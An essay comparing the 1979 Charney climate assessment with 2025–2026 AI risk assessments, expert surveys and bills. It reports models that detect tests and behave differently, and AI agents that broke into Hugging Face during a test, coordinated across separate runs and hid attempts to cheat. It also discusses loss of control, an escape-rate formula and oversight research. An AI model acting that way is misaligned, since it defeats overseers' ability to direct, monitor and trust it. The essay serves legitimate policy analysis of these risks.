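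It is not obvious who the client for the International AI Safety Report is. According to the organisers' announcement of the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. According to an encyclopedia article, *International AI Safety Report*, the thirty nations at the summit commissioned it. Both may be right, because Britain runs the project and other governments take part. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report (2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

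Bengio's group reported that in 2025 the best systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They could also finish some programming tasks that would take a person several hours, though they still failed at some simple ones. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

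The most important finding for an assessor is that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Charney's group worried that a rule for clouds which fitted the present climate might fail in a warmer one, but clouds do not change their behaviour because someone is studying them.

Like Charney's group, the contributors left policy to others. The second edition runs to 220 pages and makes no specific recommendations. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that, given the evidence, it was now up to policymakers to act. He hoped that the summit in India that month would help countries coordinate informally, but he did not expect treaties. The organisers had timed each full edition for a summit, where delegates discuss AI in general and have no particular decision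 to make, so it is hard to trace any one government action to the report.

### The United Nations panel

People had wanted an AI equivalent of the IPCC for years. Canada and France announced one in 2018, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for joint projects. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for such a body in the *Financial Times*. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 (Onmanorama, 2026).

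The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve three-year terms. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The members serve in a personal capacity and, according to the United Nations, are independent of any government, company or institution. The panel is much more representative than Charney's group, which was almost wholly American.

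The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covered seven areas, from economics to child safety. Its main warning, according to its web page, was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that the panel also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel pointed out that policymakers need evidence in order to act, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Verner Suomi made much the same point about carbon dioxide in 1979, but he could name the cause of the delay, the slow warming of the ocean.

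The panel dealt with control separately in its first thematic brief, on 21 September. The brief analysed an incident that summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test at OpenAI. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and had concealed attempts to cheat on the test.

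The panel distinguished this from an ordinary error. A program that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve when its makers improve its abilities. But if a capable program is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, better planning can make matters worse. That passage, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes, describes a mechanism that others can test. In 2017, JASON's physicists explained why neural networks are unpredictable but did not apply the point to more capable machines, as the panel did.

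On the day the brief appeared, Guterres supported it and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. The next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The US government was the one best placed to act on the panel's advice, because OpenAI and several of its main competitors are based in the United States.

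The safety report and the UN panel agree on a good deal, but Bengio led both, so their agreement adds less than it would if different people had led them. He had also warned publicly about the danger for several years, whereas in 1979 the academy asked people other than Gordon MacDonald to judge MacDonald's alarm. Having more than a hundred contributors and a panel of government nominees reduces the chance that one person's views will prevail, but a sceptic would still have reason to want an assessment led by someone else.

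Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described a different danger in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need to be free from political influence, and a body that gets the balance wrong loses its authority. The panel's broad membership should help it with governments, but it also makes narrow, technical findings harder to agree on. That may be why the July report was so much less specific than the September brief, which covered a single incident.

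### What the academies have studied

The American study of AI and biology began with an order from the White House, as Charney's had. In October 2023, President Joe Biden directed in Executive Order 14110 that the National Academies examine how AI could increase or reduce the risk of biological weapons. The Defense Department sponsored the study, and the academies limited it to transmissible agents that could cause epidemics or pandemics. The committee had twelve members, including two co-chairs.

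The committee narrowed the question further. For National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), its members assessed what they called ΔAI, the extra ability that AI-enabled biological tools give someone beyond what other methods already allow. They considered three harmful uses:

- The available tools could already design toxins, but these would probably threaten people only locally.
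- For making an existing virus or bacterium more dangerous, the tools might predict a few specific features. The data were too scarce, and the biology too complex, for much more.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one.

In every case, someone would still have to produce the agent in a laboratory, and the committee did not think AI necessarily made this easier.

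In September 2025, six months later, scientists at Stanford showed that AI could design working viruses. They had trained models on the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people, as Feldman and Feldman describe in *AI just created a working virus. The U.S. isn't prepared for that*. A virus that attacks bacteria is much simpler than one that could cause a pandemic, so this does not refute all of the committee's third finding. But anyone who had remembered the finding as "AI cannot design a virus" was out of date within six months, whereas Charney's estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was still good after thirty years.

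The committee had expected this kind of problem. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide beforehand which developments should trigger a new assessment. For example, if someone developed a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, agencies should assess the risk of its use for weapons. The Stanford work came close to meeting that condition, so the strategy held up much better than the committee's description of the tools, which was soon out of date.

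By the time the report came out on 14 March 2025, its client had changed. Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January. The academies briefed members of Congress and their staff in April and May. The committee had addressed its main recommendation to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The administration soon renamed the institute and changed its emphasis.

In November 2026 the White House required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the sequence. The policy fits the committee's view that physical production is the step to guard, but there is no good evidence that the academies' study led to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the policy without mentioning the study, and people in the industry had been asking for compulsory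 screening for their own reasons.

A family fund, rather than a government client, paid for the academies' next study of a danger from AI. Three specialists, Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna, published the study, a rapid consultation on cybersecurity, in June 2026. They thought AI would favour attackers in the near term and might favour defenders later. They also wrote that hacking abilities were developing faster than anyone could measure them, according to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026).

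On 24 September 2026 the National Academies responded to public worry about AI safety by listing their recent work on AI. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists studies of research practice, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity, none of which concerns loss of control. The Royal Society's main recent report on AI, *Science in the Age of AI* (2024), covered how AI is changing research.

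The conclusions of Stanford's hundred-year study have changed more. In 2016 its panel found no imminent threat to humanity. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the 2026 panel concluded that risks once seen as pure science fiction were now emerging, and that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be. The panel answers standing questions, so readers can compare its answers over time, but the answers are not tied to anyone's decision.

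### Four features of the 1979 study

| | Charney's group, 1979 | Academies on biology, 2025 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client with a decision | White House, during the argument over synthetic fuel | White House, but the next president revoked the order | Governments attending a summit | UN member states |
| Question | Warming if carbon dioxide doubles | What biological AI tools add to three kinds of misuse | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Seven areas in July; one incident in September |
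| Distance from the makers | None of the nine had run the five simulations | Mixed | Independent experts, relying partly on companies' tests | Members independent of companies, relying partly on company disclosures |
| Number | 3°C ± 1.5°C | None | No overall estimate | No overall estimate |

Today's assessments of AI risk have no client with a decision to make, but several bills in Congress would create one. The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Someone would then have to decide what counts as imminent and how likely a catastrophe has to be.

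In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and to pause the most advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their definition includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so officials would need a way to recognise such a system. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass. By mid-November Congress had passed no law giving the government broad powers over AI.

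It has become harder to judge whether assessors are independent of the people who make the technology. One co-chair of the biology committee, Lynda Stuart, had been executive director of the Institute for Protein Design, which develops the kind of tool the committee was judging. The other, Michael Imperiale, is a microbiologist. The mix is reasonable, since somebody on the committee had to know what the tools could do. Akio Arakawa had brought the same sort of knowledge to Charney's group.

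The greater difficulty is that the companies own the evidence. Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen worked in government laboratories, had no product to sell, and gave the Charney group their unpublished results. A company that tests its own model before releasing it decides what to test and how much to disclose. Even an entirely independent assessor may know about OpenAI's agents mainly from what OpenAI and the investigators it admits have chosen to publish.

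### The candidate numbers

The closest counterparts to the Charney report's 3°C have been estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe and of the date when machines will match people.

| Survey or panel | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) |
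| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5%, or 10% with different wording |
| 272 AI risk experts, 2026 | Each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe if nothing more is done | More than 10% for 18 of them |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
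| Forecasting panel, 2026 | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the tournament in the first row. Superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records on other questions, argued with AI experts for months, and the two groups hardly moved closer together. Their answers on catastrophe differed by a factor of almost six. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 0.4 per cent, and the experts put it at 3 per cent.

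*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of researchers, shows how much the wording of a question matters. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the date by which the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every job was 69 years later than the date they gave for every task. At least one of the two answers must be a poor guide to what they expect.

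The 2026 survey of 272 experts is the most detailed and the easiest to misuse. Peter Slattery, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked about two futures, one without further intervention and one with reasonable, cost-effective precautions. With precautions, the number of risks given more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. But American agencies usually value a life saved at $10 million or more, which makes a million deaths at least a hundred times as bad as a loss of $100 billion.

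The researchers also warned readers not to combine the risks into one figure. The combined chance depends on how far the categories overlap, which the survey did not measure. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent, but it would be 10 per cent if all 18 described the same event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The standard was demanding, since the AI had to be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' and superforecasters' dates were only three years apart, but both groups may be making the same error, because the institute thought recent test results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

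Other forecasters start from a measured trend, such as the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can finish. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Bengio's group cited a study in which that length doubled every seven months, as Antena 3 reported in *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

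The difference in doubling time compounds. Over four years, a doubling every seven months multiplies the length of task by about 115. At 4.5 months the factor is about 1,600, and at four months about 4,100. The two faster rates therefore give forecasts about 14 and 35 times as long as the slowest. All three forecasts assume that the trend will continue, and they leave open what longer tasks would mean for safety. The 2026 safety report did not choose among the possibilities for 2030, which were that progress might slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically if AI began to do AI research.

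Charney's five runs differed by only a factor of two, and his group could say which parts of the models to suspect. Nobody can do that with a survey, because when one person answers 2 per cent and another 12, there are no model parts, such as a rule for convection, to check for the cause.

### A question of the Charney kind

The likelihood that we lose control of AI depends on when capable systems arrive, who builds them, how carefully, and what governments do in the meantime. Different people would have to answer these questions. Charney's group faced a similar problem and handled it by assuming a rise in carbon dioxide rather than predicting it.

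An equivalent assessment of AI risk would take the machines' capabilities as given. For example, it could assume that a company uses the safeguards common in the summer of 2026 and assigns a million tasks in one year to agents that succeed half the time on work that takes a skilled programmer a week. It would then estimate how often the agents would get into computer systems that their operators had told them to leave alone, and keep that access for more than a day.

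This leaves out a great deal, including criminal misuse of AI and the damage an escaped agent might do. Because it also leaves out the date, people who expect such machines in 2027 and people who expect them in 2040 could accept the same answer. It also replaces the phrase "loss of control" with something an observer could count. The UN panel defines that phrase as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Access that lasts more than a day against the operators' wishes is a small, measurable case of this.

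Bengio's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests how to break the answer into parts. He repeated an old warning among researchers that people could lose control of an agent that had the wrong goal, was able to act on it and worked somewhere that did not stop it, as dpa-AFX reported. If N is the number of tasks, the expected number of escapes is

E = N × g × c × e

where g is the share of tasks in which an agent takes up a forbidden goal, c is the share of those in which it is able to get out, and e is the share of those in which the networks, passwords and monitoring fail to stop it.

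The following values are invented to show the arithmetic. With a million tasks, if g is 1 in 1,000, c is 1 in 10 and e is 1 in 100, the result is one escape a year. If each share could be three times larger or smaller, and the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the likely range runs from about 0.15 to nearly 7 escapes a year, a factor of 45. The top of Charney's range was only three times the bottom. To match that, researchers would have to know each share to within about 40 per cent. Charney's group knew the heating from doubled carbon dioxide to within 25 per cent, but that was after two decades of work on how gases absorb radiation.

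A committee that tried to answer the question would need evidence of four kinds:

- a count of all comparable tasks at two or more companies, including those in which nothing went wrong
- tests of whether agents behave the same way when they have no reason to think that anyone is testing them
- trials in which investigators set a deliberately hostile agent against a company's safeguards
- measurements of how all three shares change as agents become more capable

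The Hugging Face incident provides part of the first. It shows that g, c and e were all above zero in at least one company that summer, but a committee would also need to know how many other tasks ran without trouble, and the companies hold those records. The second is difficult because models can sometimes recognise a test. Companies and researchers can run the third now, though the result would apply only to the safeguards they tested.

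The fourth corresponds to the feedbacks in the climate calculation and is probably the largest gap. Greater capability raises c almost by definition. It might raise g, or lower it if better training makes agents more obedient. The UN panel feared that agents would learn to plan around safeguards, which would raise e. Without that measurement, the answer would describe the agents of 2026 rather than the more capable ones in the question.

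If agents act together, the formula still gives the right average, but the average becomes misleading. An average of one escape a year could mean one agent escaping every year, or a thousand escaping at once every thousand years. The second pattern is much more dangerous, and it is realistic, because in the summer of 2026 the agents coordinated across runs that were supposed to be separate.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, answers a question of this type by estimating how often a weaker AI could successfully supervise a stronger one. It uses four games and measures strength in Elo points, the scale that ranks chess players. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger, enough to make it roughly a ten-to-one favourite, the estimated success rate was 52 per cent in a debating game, 14 per cent in a game of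 hidden roles, 10 per cent in detecting sabotaged computer code and 9 per cent in a war game. Like Charney's, the result is conditional, and a critic can check each step. But the rates differ by a factor of more than five, and no one knows which game most resembles a company supervising its own agents.

### Would a consensus number help?

Thompson argues that the survey figures already justify action, because regulators in nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable. That judgment requires an estimate of the risk. Tegmark goes further and urges AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly capable system, as the physicist Arthur Compton did for the chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. He thinks that if several companies published this figure, it would create the political will for international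 rules.

The history of climate sensitivity gives them some support, because people in very different jobs could use the same range and critics had a calculation to respond to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue the opposite in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because there have been many accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that stating this judgement as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

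Their argument is strong against the figures in the surveys. It is weaker against the conditional question, because agents carry out so many tasks that an insurer could calculate a rate of forbidden actions. The argument is strong again when someone extrapolates that rate to agents far more capable than any that exist. It also applies to Tegmark's request, because companies have no theory of their models' goals comparable to the theory of nuclear reactions that Compton's colleagues used in their calculations.

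The two sides also disagree about how long a number would stay useful. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same radiation in every decade, so 1970s research on the heating it causes was still useful in the 2000s. An AI company can replace its best model within months with one that was trained differently and has different faults. Bengio's group issued an update in October 2025, nine months after its first report, because its members thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. A measured rate of escapes might be obsolete before a committee had agreed on it, and officials who kept quoting it would be worse informed than if they had no figure.

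The biology committee's if-then strategy avoids some of this. Experts who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on what would alarm them, for instance an agent that keeps forbidden access for a day during a company's own tests. That agreement would still hold when a new model appeared, because the same test would apply to it. But someone must have the authority to respond when a test gives an alarming result. The 2025 committee assigned that work to the Defense Department and an AI institute when the priorities of both were already changing. The proposed Frontier Act would assign it to the commerce secretary, who does not yet have the power to do it.
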